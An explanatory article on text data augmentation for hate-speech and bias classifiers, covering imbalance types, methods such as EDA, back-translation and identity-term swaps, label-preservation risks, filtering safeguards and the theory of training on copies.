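# Text data augmentation: training on altered copies, the problem of repetition, and the balancing of hate-speech and bias datasets

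## What text augmentation is and which imbalances it is meant to correct

Text data augmentation enlarges a collection of example texts without gathering new ones. Someone makes small changes to texts that people have already labelled, such as swapping in a synonym or translating a sentence into another language and back, and adds the changed copies under the original labels. *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (natural language processing), by Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2021), uses the term more widely for any strategy that makes the examples more diverse without collecting new data, including having a model write texts from scratch. Developers of software that detects hateful or biased language use augmentation because the examples they need most are the hardest to collect.

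Data augmentation came from image recognition. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone rotates it or shifts its colours, so programmers could multiply their pictures with little effort. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) explain in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* that text is harder to treat this way because adding one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

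### Classifiers, training and overfitting

A text classifier is a program that gives each text a label from a fixed list, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". It learns from texts that people have already labelled, called the training set, rather than from hand-written rules. Training continues until its labels mostly match theirs. Its developers then check it on a test set of labelled texts that they kept out of the training.

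Suppose a moderation team labels 1,000 posts and finds 80 of them hateful. It trains a classifier on these posts and tests it on another 1,000 with the same make-up. If several of the 80 hateful posts happen to mention buses, the classifier may treat "bus" as a sign of hate. It will then do well on the posts it trained on and badly on the new ones. This is called overfitting, which means the classifier has learned accidental patterns in its training set that do not hold elsewhere.

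Small and uniform collections make overfitting more likely. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets and warn that those with little abusive content have too little variety in how the abuse is worded. In an extreme case they cite, a single author wrote 99% of the racist tweets in a much-used set that Waseem and Hovy labelled for racism and sexism. A classifier could do well on that category just by learning how that person writes.

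### Why labelled hateful text is scarce

Hate speech is a small part of what people post. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, a representative sample of one day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. *HateDay* (2024), which also studied a single day on Twitter, reports an average of 0.7%, with rates below 2% in every language and country it covers. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since the 2026 study followed Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct and *HateDay* also counts hate against political groups. At 0.29%, the moderation team would have to read about 27,600 random posts to find its 80 hateful ones.

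Most researchers collect data by searching for keywords or by looking in communities with a reputation for abuse, so their datasets contain far more abuse than ordinary traffic does. Vidgen and Derczynski found in their review that abusive content makes up 36.7% of the average dataset, and they estimate that its share "in the wild" is probably under 1%.

Reading the material also hurts people. In a survey of annotators for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62% reported that labelling toxic text harmed their well-being more than similar work without it. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 professional moderators at one company. About 77% had encountered hate speech at work, and 24% showed moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content daily were worse off than those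 who saw it less often. A third had also seen child sexual abuse material, so the figures do not isolate the effect of hateful text.

Tweet datasets also shrink after they are published. To protect users' privacy, many researchers share only tweet IDs, and anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from the platform. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, checked 127,491 tweets from three datasets and found 45.6% of them gone. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) reports a loss of roughly 25% for another collection. The worst loss was in the Waseem and Hovy set, where only 12 of the 1,970 tweets labelled racist remained. Nearly all the missing ones came from suspended accounts, and judging by who wrote them, most were probably lost when one prolific author was suspended.

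Tonneau and colleagues looked up their tweets again after five months and found that only 20.4% of the hateful ones had disappeared, hardly more than for other tweets. This suggests that platforms do not delete most hate. The datasets that Evans and colleagues checked were years old, so their accounts had far longer to disappear. Deletion seems to be concentrated in a few accounts, which is a problem for any dataset that relies heavily on them.

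### Scoring a classifier when one label is rare

A classifier that answers "not hateful" every time gets 920 of the 1,000 posts in the test set right, because only 80 are hateful. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 92%, but it finds none of the hateful posts.

For this reason researchers use scores that look at the hateful class directly. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. A program can buy either one cheaply: flag everything, and recall is 100% while precision is 8%. The F1 score combines the two in a harmonic mean,

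F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Flagging everything earns an F1 of 0.15, where a plain average would have given a flattering 0.54. The hate-class F1 is this score for the hateful label. One can calculate the same score for "not hateful", and the plain average of both is the macro-F1, in which the 80 hateful posts count as much as the 920 others.

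Now compare the do-nothing classifier with one that flags 100 posts and is right about 50 of them.

| Score | Always "not hateful" | Flags 100 posts, 50 correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Precision on hateful posts | no flags, so counted as 0 | 50% |
| Recall on hateful posts | 0% | 62.5% |
| Hate-class F1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| F1 on "not hateful" | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

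Hate-class F1 can distinguish them, unlike accuracy, but it depends on how much hate speech the test set contains. Vidgen and Derczynski give the reverse case, in which 70% of a dataset is hate speech. A program that labels everything hateful then gets 70% precision and 100% recall, which is an F1 of 0.82.

A classifier's precision also falls when hateful posts are rarer. The classifier in the right-hand column wrongly flags 50 of 920 harmless posts, about 5.4%. If it had the same error rates on traffic where 0.29% of posts are hateful, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. This calculation is idealised, but it agrees with the results Tonneau and colleagues got from running real detectors on their representative sample, where no cutoff gave both high precision and high recall. A large share of the false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. The detectors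 were better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, which is good enough to decide what human moderators should read first.

### Three things that "balancing" can mean

When someone proposes to balance a hate-speech or bias dataset, it is worth asking which lopsidedness they have in mind.

Class imbalance is a shortage of examples with one label, such as 80 hateful posts against 920 harmless ones. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) still lists it among the major challenges in hate speech detection. Because the rare class contributes little to the total error, a classifier can drift during training towards labelling every post harmless.

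Group imbalance concerns which groups the hateful posts are about. Suppose that of the team's 80 hateful posts, 45 attack women, 30 an ethnic minority, four deaf people and one older people. The classifier then has only one example of hate against older people to learn from. Real collections are often this skewed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *PersonaHate* that the three most frequent target groups make up 44.4% of the labelled instances in HateXplain, a widely used set of social media posts, while the ten rarest together make up 2.7%. The pool that Evans and colleagues assembled from nine datasets was fairly balanced by class, with 40% of its 202,140 entries biased, but it held 10,613 entries about race and only 23 about age.

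Detectors perform unevenly across groups. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, on machine-written posts about 34 groups. Recall was 85.1% for posts about religion and 73.0% for posts about sexuality. F1 for individual groups ranged from 92.8% for Christians to 63.5% for straight people. The test did not vary the training data, so it cannot show that missing examples caused the gaps.

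A classifier has identity-term bias when it treats the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. Suppose the word "deaf" appears in six of the team's posts, and four of those are hateful. The classifier may then flag "My deaf neighbour is teaching me to sign." *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit, used comments from Wikipedia talk pages to show how imbalances in training data can produce this kind of bias. According to *SS-BERT* (2021), the bias arises because names of groups appear much more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) adds that the problem is especially common in datasets built by keyword search. An early model behind Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service, gave high toxicity scores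 to harmless sentences containing words like "gay" and "lesbian". Tests in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) show that a later version, after work to reduce the bias, still did this, but less.

The usual way to correct identity-term bias is to add harmless texts that mention the group, but this worsens class imbalance because the harmless class is already too large.

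Correcting one imbalance can leave another unchanged and make a third worse. If the team makes ten altered versions of every hateful post, the hateful class grows from 80 posts to 880, which nearly removes the class imbalance with the 920 harmless posts. The group imbalance stays the same, because the one post about older people becomes 11 and the 45 about women become 495. If the altered versions keep the group's name, "deaf" now appears in 44 hateful posts and still only two harmless ones, so the word is much more strongly linked to hate than before. Experiments are needed to show how much this harms a trained classifier.

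The team could also balance its classes by discarding 840 harmless posts, a method called undersampling. Evans and colleagues ruled this out for their own data because cutting every category to the size of the smallest would have left 23 entries in each.

### Exact copies, altered copies and generated examples

Papers often use "augmentation" for several different ways of adding hateful posts. An exact copy repeats a labelled original, and repeating a whole class this way is called oversampling. Because the text is the same, copying adds no risk of a wrong label, but it also adds no new wording. An altered copy changes one original and keeps its label. This adds some new wording, but the change may make the label wrong. A generated example is a new text that a language model writes from a prompt, for instance a hateful post about a named group. This can add the most variety, but it also leaves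 the most room for error, since the label depends on the model having followed the prompt. Casula and Tonelli guard against such errors by training a second classifier on the original posts and keeping only the generated texts whose intended label it confirms.

A good result for generated examples is therefore weak evidence about synonym swaps. Even when synonym swaps improve a classifier, it is hard to know whether the changed words helped until someone compares them with plain oversampling.

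Advocates of augmentation say that more varied examples should make overfitting less likely, because the classifier has fewer accidental patterns to learn, and that extra examples of the scarce label or group should restore the balance. But if the new texts are too close to the originals, the classifier trains on the same few posts again and again, which Feng and colleagues warn may make overfitting worse. Evans and colleagues likewise expect augmentation "in excess" to leave a dataset stale or repetitive. If the new texts differ too much from the originals, they no longer resemble the texts the classifier will be used on.

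The other worry is label preservation, the requirement that an altered copy still deserves the label of its original. Bayer and colleagues note that many methods meet it only with high probability. It is unusually hard to meet in hate speech, because whether a sentence is hateful depends on the society in which people read it. Evans and colleagues consider swapping one group for another. A sentence that declares hatred of Muslims is still hateful if "nurses" replaces "Muslims". A sentence that calls all Muslims terrorists repeats a stereotype with real consequences, but if "girls" replaces "Muslims", it becomes an odd generalisation that no one believes. By their definition the new sentence is not biased, so copying the old label to it would train the classifier on a false label.

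They decided against augmentation for this reason and trained on the imbalanced data. The classifier scored an F1 of 0 on age every time that category was tested, and they removed it from the classifier's categories for the next round of experiments.

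## How altered copies are made

Some methods change a single word and others rewrite the whole text, so how often an altered copy no longer fits its label depends on the method. The number of wrong labels also grows with the number of copies. The moderation team has 80 hateful posts and 920 harmless ones, so it needs 840 more hateful examples to balance its classes. It would make eleven copies each of 40 hateful posts and ten copies each of the other 40.

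The methods are easiest to compare on a harmless sentence. This one has ten words, and the team would label it "not hateful":

*My deaf neighbour is teaching me to sign this summer.*

### Random word edits: EDA

EDA, short for "easy data augmentation", needs only a list of synonyms and a random number generator. Wei and Zou (2019) introduced it in *EDA*. For a sentence of l words, the program works as follows:

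1. Take a change rate α, for instance 0.1, and calculate n = αl. Here n = 0.1 × 10 = 1.
2. Pick one of the four operations below at random and apply it.
3. Save the result under the label of the original.
4. Repeat until the sentence has its set number of copies.

| Operation | What the program does | Possible copy |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces n words with random synonyms | My deaf neighbour is instructing me to sign this summer. |
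| Random insertion | Puts a synonym of a random word in a random place, n times | My deaf summertime neighbour is teaching me to sign this summer. |
| Random swap | Makes two random words trade places, n times | My summer neighbour is teaching me to sign this deaf. |
| Random deletion | Removes each word with probability p = α | My neighbour is teaching me to sign this summer. |

The formula makes n depend on sentence length because a long sentence can take more changes before its label stops fitting. The synonyms come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The program looks up synonyms only for content words, so it doesn't replace words like "my" and "to". Wei and Zou suggest an α of 0.05 or 0.1 and between 4 and 16 copies per original, with fewer copies for larger training sets. They chose these values by measuring accuracy on tasks such as sorting reviews, where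 EDA helped most when data was scarce.

A copy made this way keeps most of the original words but may change their meaning. "Instructing me to sign", for example, sounds as if the neighbour wants a signature on a contract. Li, Hou and Che (2021) note in *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* that no thesaurus method can determine which meaning of a word the writer intended.

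Random deletion sometimes leaves a sentence unchanged. If each word is deleted with probability p = 0.1, a ten-word sentence has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of losing no words. At p = 0.05, the chance is about 60%. Unless the program checks for unchanged sentences, many of the examples it adds will be exact copies of the originals.

Wei and Zou tested whether altered copies keep their labels. They trained a classifier on a set of pro and con statements, made nine copies of each test sentence, and plotted the classifier's internal representations of the originals and copies. The copies lay close to their originals, which suggests that most kept their labels. The test is weaker than it looks because it doesn't show how a person would label the copies. For example, a classifier that ignores "not" will place "not good" right beside "good".

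A gentler variant, AEDA, inserts only punctuation marks. Inoshita (2026), who included it in the benchmark *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, notes that it keeps every word of the sentence. The label is therefore fairly likely to stay correct, but the classifier sees no new words.

### Filling in blanked words

Few words have true synonyms, so EDA soon runs out of variety. Masked-word replacement blanks out a word and has a language model fill the gap from the words around it. If "sign" is blanked out in "My deaf neighbour is teaching me to sign this summer", the model might suggest "swim", "cook" or "drive". None of these is a synonym for "sign", but each makes a natural and harmless sentence.

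Kobayashi (2018) worked out the method in *Contextual Augmentation*. For a sentence S and a word w at position i, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of fitting the gap, written p(· | S∖{w}). The program then draws a word at random from the adjusted distribution

p_τ ∝ p^(1/τ),

where the "temperature" τ sets how adventurous the choice is. Near zero, the program always takes the likeliest word. At very high values, it takes any word at all.

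The model can predict replacement words that fit the sentence but contradict its label. Kobayashi's example is the film review "the actors are fantastic", which has a positive label. Replacing "actors" with "movies" or "stories", which the model can predict, keeps the label correct. For "fantastic", however, the model gives high probabilities to "bad" and "terrible" as well as "good", and using "bad" or "terrible" would produce a negative review with a positive label.

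Kobayashi therefore gave the model the label y, so that it calculates p(· | y, S∖{w}). The suggested replacements for "fantastic" then included "funny", "honest" and "entertaining" with a positive label, and "tired", "forgettable" and "dull" with a negative one. In *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*, Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018) did the same with BERT, a model trained to guess hidden words. BERT normally receives a signal marking which of two sentences each word belongs to, and they used that signal for the label instead. They then trained the model further on the labelled dataset, blanked one or two words per sentence, and had it fill them in.

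A model that takes the label into account must first learn it from examples, and the moderation team's only examples of "hateful" are the 80 posts it wants to multiply. Bayer and colleagues warn that with so little data, the label-aware version of BERT may no longer preserve labels.

### Translating and rephrasing whole sentences

Back-translation translates a text into another language and back again. Inoshita's benchmark translates English text through German. Our sentence might come back as "My deaf neighbour is teaching me sign language this summer." If the system produces k translations of the original and translates each of them back in k ways, it yields up to k² rewordings, though many may be identical.

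Back-translation usually preserves the content of a text but often loses the writer's style, because translation systems tend towards standard phrasing. That hardly matters for a sentence about a neighbour, but the tone of an abusive text can be what makes it abusive. Guragain, Poudel and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *NLPineers@ NLU of Devanagari Script Languages 2025*, where they back-translated hateful posts in Hindi and Nepali through English. The respectful Nepali words for "you", *tapai* and *hajur*, often came back as the informal *timi*, because English has only one "you".

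A large language model can rephrase more freely. Asked to say the same thing in other words, it might write "This summer I'm learning sign language from my neighbour, who is deaf." The word order and much of the wording change, but the meaning stays the same. How well this works depends on the instructions. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how models label online comments, uses a prompt that requires the model to keep the comment's meaning, tone and level of rudeness exactly the same. Without that instruction, a model trained to be polite may well soften an insult.

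Instructions do not always control how far a model's paraphrases depart from the original. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to write three paraphrases of each sentence, with instructions to keep its tense, register and content. Some paraphrases were still nearly literal copies and others strayed too far, so the researchers added a filter.

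The size of the model that writes the copies also matters. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on rewriting openly harmful posts as veiled ones. The smaller version often just repeated its instructions. The larger one completed the task, taking 9.58 seconds a post on a single high-end processor, or about 136 hours for 51,000 posts. At that speed the moderation team's 840 copies would take a little over two hours, so computing time is no obstacle for a small dataset.

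Many commercial models refuse some requests to write hateful text, but they do so inconsistently. When Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to edit harmful posts for *People Make Better Edits*, it sometimes returned a stock refusal and sometimes complied with the same prompt. If a model more often refuses to edit the most vicious posts, the copies will over-represent the milder ones.

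Apart from any effect on balance, rephrasing could make datasets easier to share. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) used a language model to rewrite whole datasets of abusive posts, and a manual check found that the rewritten texts could not be traced to the originals online. Researchers who now share only tweet IDs could share such texts instead, and these would remain available after the original accounts disappeared.

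All these methods make each copy from a particular post, whereas generated examples are not based on any one post. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, start from 2,285 short descriptions of imaginary people and have eight language models write hate speech in the voice of each person, aimed at 34 groups.

### Swapping the group and reversing the label

An identity-term swap replaces one group's name with another's and keeps the label, with the aim of reducing identity-term bias. Our sentence could become "My blind neighbour is teaching me to sign this summer", which is still harmless. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Training the classifier on both sentences with the same label should make the group's name matter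 less, though experiments are needed to test whether it does.

*Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022) describes three ways to alter a text, which give different results when the text names two groups. For example, the sentence "My deaf neighbour is teaching my hearing brother" contains the pair "deaf" and "hearing". Replacement changes every "deaf" to "hearing", so both people are described as hearing. A two-way swap gives "My hearing neighbour is teaching my deaf brother". Blanking replaces each group name with a placeholder, so the classifier's input shows that the text mentions a group but not which one.

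Swapping one group's name for another leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, even where it no longer fits. Garg and colleagues point out that changing "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church" requires changing "church" as well. They also found a harder problem, asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" uses a group's name as an insult but "That's so straight" does not, so the two sentences should not have the same label.

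They argue that harmless comments are safer to swap than toxic ones. A harmless remark about one group usually stays harmless about another, but a stereotype often does not carry over, as in the example from Evans and colleagues. They therefore restricted one version of their training method to non-toxic comments. *TIDE* (2023) likewise makes swaps only for labels that identity should not influence. The restriction makes sense, but it means that swaps are safest for the class that the moderation team already has too many examples of.

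A counterfactual edit reverses a text's label with as few changes as possible. Our sentence might become "My neighbour is deaf, so he is unfit to teach me this summer", which demeans deaf people. The two versions share their topic and most of their words, so a classifier trained on both has to rely on the differences between them. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), a language model makes the opposite edit, rewriting hateful posts as harmless ones and then checking that the content remains and the toxicity is gone.

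The typical failure is an edit that leaves the label unchanged. Sen and colleagues had three models edit sexist and hateful posts, and two of the researchers labelled 600 of the results without looking at the originals. The original label still applied to 57% of the edits in the sexism set and 70% in the hate-speech set. ChatGPT did best, failing on 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech edits. The other two models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, tended to change too little. Flan-T5, for example, turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is just as much a stereotype. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may fail less often, but a team would have to check its edits to know.

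### Why a hateful label is easy to lose

None of the copies in the EDA table is hateful, even the ones that make no sense. Random changes rarely turn a harmless sentence into an attack. They can more easily make a hateful sentence harmless, because its label may depend on a word or two. The moderation team needs more hateful sentences, so this is a problem for them.

Bayer and colleagues call the probability that a method preserves the label its "safety". A rough calculation shows how safety can drop for hateful posts. Suppose each hateful post has ten words, five of them content words, and one content word carries the hate. At α = 0.1, deletion removes that word in one copy out of ten, and synonym replacement changes it in one out of five. If the program uses the four operations equally often, about 21 of the 840 copies lose the word and another 42 have it replaced. Some replacements will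 be just as hateful, so the total of 63 is an upper estimate of the copies that lose their hateful meaning through these two operations. It leaves out swaps that scramble the meaning.

Combining edits raises the risk that a copy loses what made the original offensive. In *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection with Deep Learning and Transfer Learning* (2021), Wei, Gupta and colleagues sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. They found that copies made with a single operation were too similar to their originals, so they applied several at once. Their example is a crude tweet about making a woman cry. The copy omits the insulting word for the woman and replaces the swear word at the end with "holy". One swear word remains, but much of the offensive content is gone.

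Swapping or deleting words can also change the meaning of a sentence that contains a negation. In an example from Bayer and colleagues, a random swap turns "I did not like the movie, but the popcorn was good" into "I did like the movie, but the popcorn was not good". Deletion can do more damage. Removing "not" from "Deaf people should not be allowed to teach" turns a discriminatory statement into a supportive one.

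Sarcasm survives small edits better than large ones. "Lovely, another one of them moving in next door" is hostile, but a program that takes it literally may rephrase it as "I'm glad that another of them is moving in." Coded terms, however, can lose their hidden meaning in a single edit. Some antisemitic writers say "globalists" when they mean Jews, and replacing the word with "internationalists" from a thesaurus removes that reference while keeping the dictionary meaning.

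Reclaimed words cause errors in the harmless class as well. When a gay writer says "we're queer and proud", a thesaurus may list older, abusive synonyms for "queer". Replacing the word with one of them turns a statement of pride into a slur that is still labeled "not hateful". The label may also depend on who is speaking, which the text alone does not record.

*PEACE 2.0* (2026), a tool for analysing hate speech, offers edits meant to leave veiled hatred intact, such as replacing a name or adjusting a word of degree like "very". It also offers EDA and back-translation, which have no such safeguard.

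### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is a list of protected words that the program may not change, such as slurs, negations and names of groups. The list protects only the words someone has thought to include, and it needs frequent updates because coded terms change quickly. Bayer and colleagues cite an argument by Rizos and co-workers that replacing words pushes a hate-speech classifier to rely less on single words and more on the pattern of the sentence. Protecting slurs and group names works against this, because every copy keeps the same ones.

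A similarity threshold works on whole sentences. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares the original, a, with the copy, b, by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Guragain and colleagues kept a back-translated post only if this value was above 0.9, a cutoff they chose by trial.

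A high similarity cutoff favours copies that barely differ from their originals, which makes them safer but less varied. Even then, a copy may not keep its original label. In the datasets that Sen and colleagues used, human counterfactual edits reversed the label of sexist posts with an average of 2.4 word changes, and the edited posts still had a similarity of 0.81 to the originals. Flan-T5's edits, many of which failed to reverse the label, averaged 0.91. Similarity is therefore somewhat informative about the label, but the gap is narrow. These figures come from a different embedding model, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.9 cutoff.

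One method in Inoshita's benchmark removes the labelling risk by returning only real training texts, which people have already labelled. It picks a point between two examples of the same class in embedding space and returns the training text nearest to that point. This makes it a form of oversampling.

A third safeguard is to train a classifier on the original examples and keep only the generated ones whose labels it confirms. Casula and Tonelli, who use this filter, expected about a third of the generated texts to pass, as in earlier work, so they had each of their 16 set-ups write 50,000 hateful texts to obtain 15,000. Several set-ups reached that target, but in two of them only about 300 hateful texts passed.

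The researchers trained the filter on the same set of 1,000 posts they were trying to expand, which limits its accuracy. A classifier trained that way reached a hate-class F1 of 0.65 overall and 0.49 on posts about religion. If the original posts contain no example of a certain insult, the filter may classify a text that uses it as harmless and discard it. The texts that pass therefore tend to resemble the originals, and the filter is most likely to remove the unfamiliar wording that would have helped the final classifier most.

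*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) filters edited texts with a classifier that takes the original and the edited text together and estimates whether the label has changed. The method therefore doesn't assume that every edit keeps the label or that every edit flips it.

A language model can also filter the copies. One method in Inoshita's benchmark has a model score each new text on five aspects and drops those with a combined score below 3. This needs no training on the originals, but a model that both writes and scores the copies may miss its own misreadings. If it took a sarcastic post literally, it would probably accept a literal paraphrase. Bayer and colleagues mention the option of keeping doubtful copies but training on less certain labels, such as 90% hateful.

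Human checks catch errors that automatic filters miss. Casula and Tonelli had two annotators read 1,120 of the texts that had passed their filter. In 12 of the 16 set-ups, the label was right for 74% to 96% of the texts. In the other four, the annotators found every text they read to be nonsense. The filter, which checked only the label, had passed 11,000 or more "hateful" texts from each of those four. In the set-ups that named a target group, at most two thirds of the texts were about that group.

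Somebody has to read the copies to check their labels. Checking all 840 is almost as much work as labelling the first 1,000 posts, and this time nearly every post is abusive. It still takes far less reading than finding 840 new hateful posts in ordinary traffic. Checking a sample of 100 would show the team roughly how many labels are wrong, but not which ones.

### The balancing sum with filters and groups

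If a third of the copies pass the filter, the team must make 2,520 to keep 840, or an average of 31.5 per original. The copies that pass will not be spread evenly across the originals, since a post with a plain insult yields copies that pass easily and a post with a veiled insult may yield none. To keep the balance within the class, the team has to count the copies kept from each post.

Suppose the team also wants to correct the group imbalance, so that the 920 hateful examples include 230 for each of the four groups that its 80 posts attack. It still needs 840 copies in total, but their distribution among the groups is very different.

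| Group attacked | Original posts | Copies needed | Copies per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 45 | 185 | 4.1 |
| An ethnic minority | 30 | 200 | 6.7 |
| Deaf people | 4 | 226 | 56.5 |
| Older people | 1 | 229 | 229 |

Four or five rewordings of each post are enough for women, but for older people the classifier would train on 230 versions of a single post. It would then also train on any mistake in that post's label 230 times.

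## Theory: what a copy can and cannot add

The 230 versions of one post about older people would make up a quarter of the team's balanced hateful class. What a classifier could learn from them depends on how training uses repeated and nearly repeated texts. A few lines of algebra show the effect of exact copies. The effect of altered copies is harder to work out, and theories about it rest on an assumption that is often false for hateful text.

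### An exact copy is a weight

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, its parameters θ, to reduce a penalty called the loss. The loss on one post is near zero when the classifier is confident of the right label, and it grows as the classifier becomes confident of the wrong one. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on post i. With n posts, training looks for the θ that makes the average as small as possible:

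L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Now repeat post j until it appears k times. The training set has n + k − 1 entries, and the average becomes

L′(θ) = [1/(n + k − 1)] × [k ℓⱼ(θ) + Σ_{i≠j} ℓᵢ(θ)]

The fraction in front is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect which θ minimizes the loss. The rest is the original sum with post j counted k times, which is the same as keeping one copy and multiplying its loss by k. Filling 920 places with 80 hateful posts gives each post an average weight of 11.5.

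The copies add no new information, since anyone with the original 1,000 posts and a list of repetition counts could rebuild the enlarged set exactly. Copying can also make a chance pattern look well supported. For example, if eight hateful posts and no harmless ones happen to mention buses, copying turns those eight posts into 92.

Copies do add training steps, because programs usually update θ after each small batch of posts. In batches of 16, one pass through 1,000 posts takes 63 updates, and one pass through 1,840 takes 115. Any improvement could come from the longer training alone, which the team could have gotten by running more passes over the originals. This is another reason to compare altered copies with plain oversampling, as researchers have done for general text classification.

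Weights and copies can behave differently in practice, even though they share a loss. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) traces the difference to the noise in updates computed from only a few posts. Suppose the program updates θ after every post. With weights that balance the classes, only one update in 12.5 uses a hateful post, but that update is 6.25 times its normal size. With copies, half of the updates use hateful posts, at normal size. The average update is the same, but the weighted updates vary much more. In a toy problem with a better and a worse solution, weighted training started beside the better one and drifted to the worse, while resampling stayed near the better one. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives the same reason for the greater stability of oversampling.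 Larger batches should narrow the gap, because they average out some of the noise.

Emphasis also matters less for a very flexible classifier. If it can fit all 1,000 posts almost perfectly, the loss on each post is close to zero, and multiplying some of those losses by 11.5 changes little. A large pretrained model can probably fit a dataset this small that closely.

### Training on a neighbourhood

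An altered copy puts a different text into the average. The standard account of what this does comes from Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, who set out *Vicinal Risk Minimization* in 2000. Ordinary training acts as if the only inputs that could ever occur were the ones in the training set. They replace each example with a neighbourhood, meaning a range of similar inputs with a probability for each, and average the loss over that:

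R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_{x∼Pᵢ} [ℓ(θ; x, yᵢ)]

Pᵢ is the neighbourhood of example i, yᵢ is its label, and E is the average over texts x drawn from Pᵢ. In text augmentation, the program that makes the copies defines the neighbourhood. If EDA were run on a post many thousands of times, the frequencies of the different outputs would approximate Pᵢ. The team's ten or eleven copies per post are a small sample from it. If the program always returned the post unchanged, the formula would reduce to the ordinary average loss.

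Chapelle and colleagues tried the idea on breast cancer records with 30 measurements each. With ten training examples, the error rate was 9.6%, against 11.1% for a well-tuned standard classifier. With 80 examples, the rates were 3.7% and 4.0%. Neighbourhoods helped most when data was scarcest. However, a measurement can change slightly without changing the diagnosis, whereas changing a word in a text can change its label.

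By their account, the method can succeed either because the neighbourhoods resemble the real distribution of inputs or because the classifier is too simple to go far wrong. A large neural network is not simple, so the moderation team would have to rely on neighbourhoods that resemble real inputs. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) later proved error bounds that support the method but still described the general theory as incomplete.

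For hateful text, the weak point in the formula is the label yᵢ, because every text in the neighbourhood gets the label of the original, however much the program has changed it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Text Augmentation in a Multi-Task View*, call the underlying assumption smoothness, meaning that similar texts should have similar probabilities of occurring with a given label. EDA breaks this assumption when it deletes the "not" from "Deaf people should not be allowed to teach", because the formula still labels the result as hateful.

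Of the 63 or so EDA copies that may lose their hateful word, any that kept the group's name would push the classifier towards identity-term bias, so these errors would not cancel out as random ones do.

One way to limit the damage is to give the copies less say. Wei and colleagues split the loss in two,

J = γ_O J_O + γ_aug J_aug,

with J_O the average loss on originals, J_aug the average loss on copies, and weights γ that add up to 1. If the team simply pooled everything, its 80 originals would carry 8.7% of the weight of the hateful class. With both γ values at 0.5, they would carry half. On movie reviews and two other general tasks, this split let the researchers change 30% to 50% of the words with good results, whereas training on copies alone worked best at 5% or 10%. The classifier's grip on the real examples apparently made up for some bad copies. None of the three tasks involved abuse,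 where the bad copies would lean in one direction.

### Regularisation and invariance

Later theory asks what a classifier takes away from its neighbourhoods. Part of the answer is a general caution that has nothing to do with the subject. Suppose a program turns each text into a list of numbers x and scores it as w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and suppose the loss is the squared error. Make noisy copies by adding a random ε to x, with mean zero and variance σ² in every position. The average loss over all such copies is

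E[(w·(x + ε) + b − y)²] = (w·x + b − y)² + σ²|w|²

because the cross term averages to zero. The first part is the ordinary loss on the original. The second is a charge for large weights, which statisticians know as ridge regression. Penalties like this are called regularisation, and they discourage a classifier from leaning heavily on any one feature, such as the word "bus". But neither x nor y appears in the charge. It would be the same for posts about hate, films or the weather, so it can reduce overfitting without teaching the classifier anything about hate.

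Altered copies can also teach invariance, which means giving the same output when some feature of the input changes. In image recognition, training on slightly rotated digits teaches a classifier that a tilt doesn't matter. In the formula of Chapelle and colleagues, this stretches each neighbourhood in the direction of the tilt. For text, replacing words with synonyms stretches the neighbourhood along word choice, and swapping identity terms stretches it along the name of the group. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) finds both effects together in one family of classifiers, where augmentation averages the features of a text's altered forms and adds a penalty that grows with how much those forms vary.

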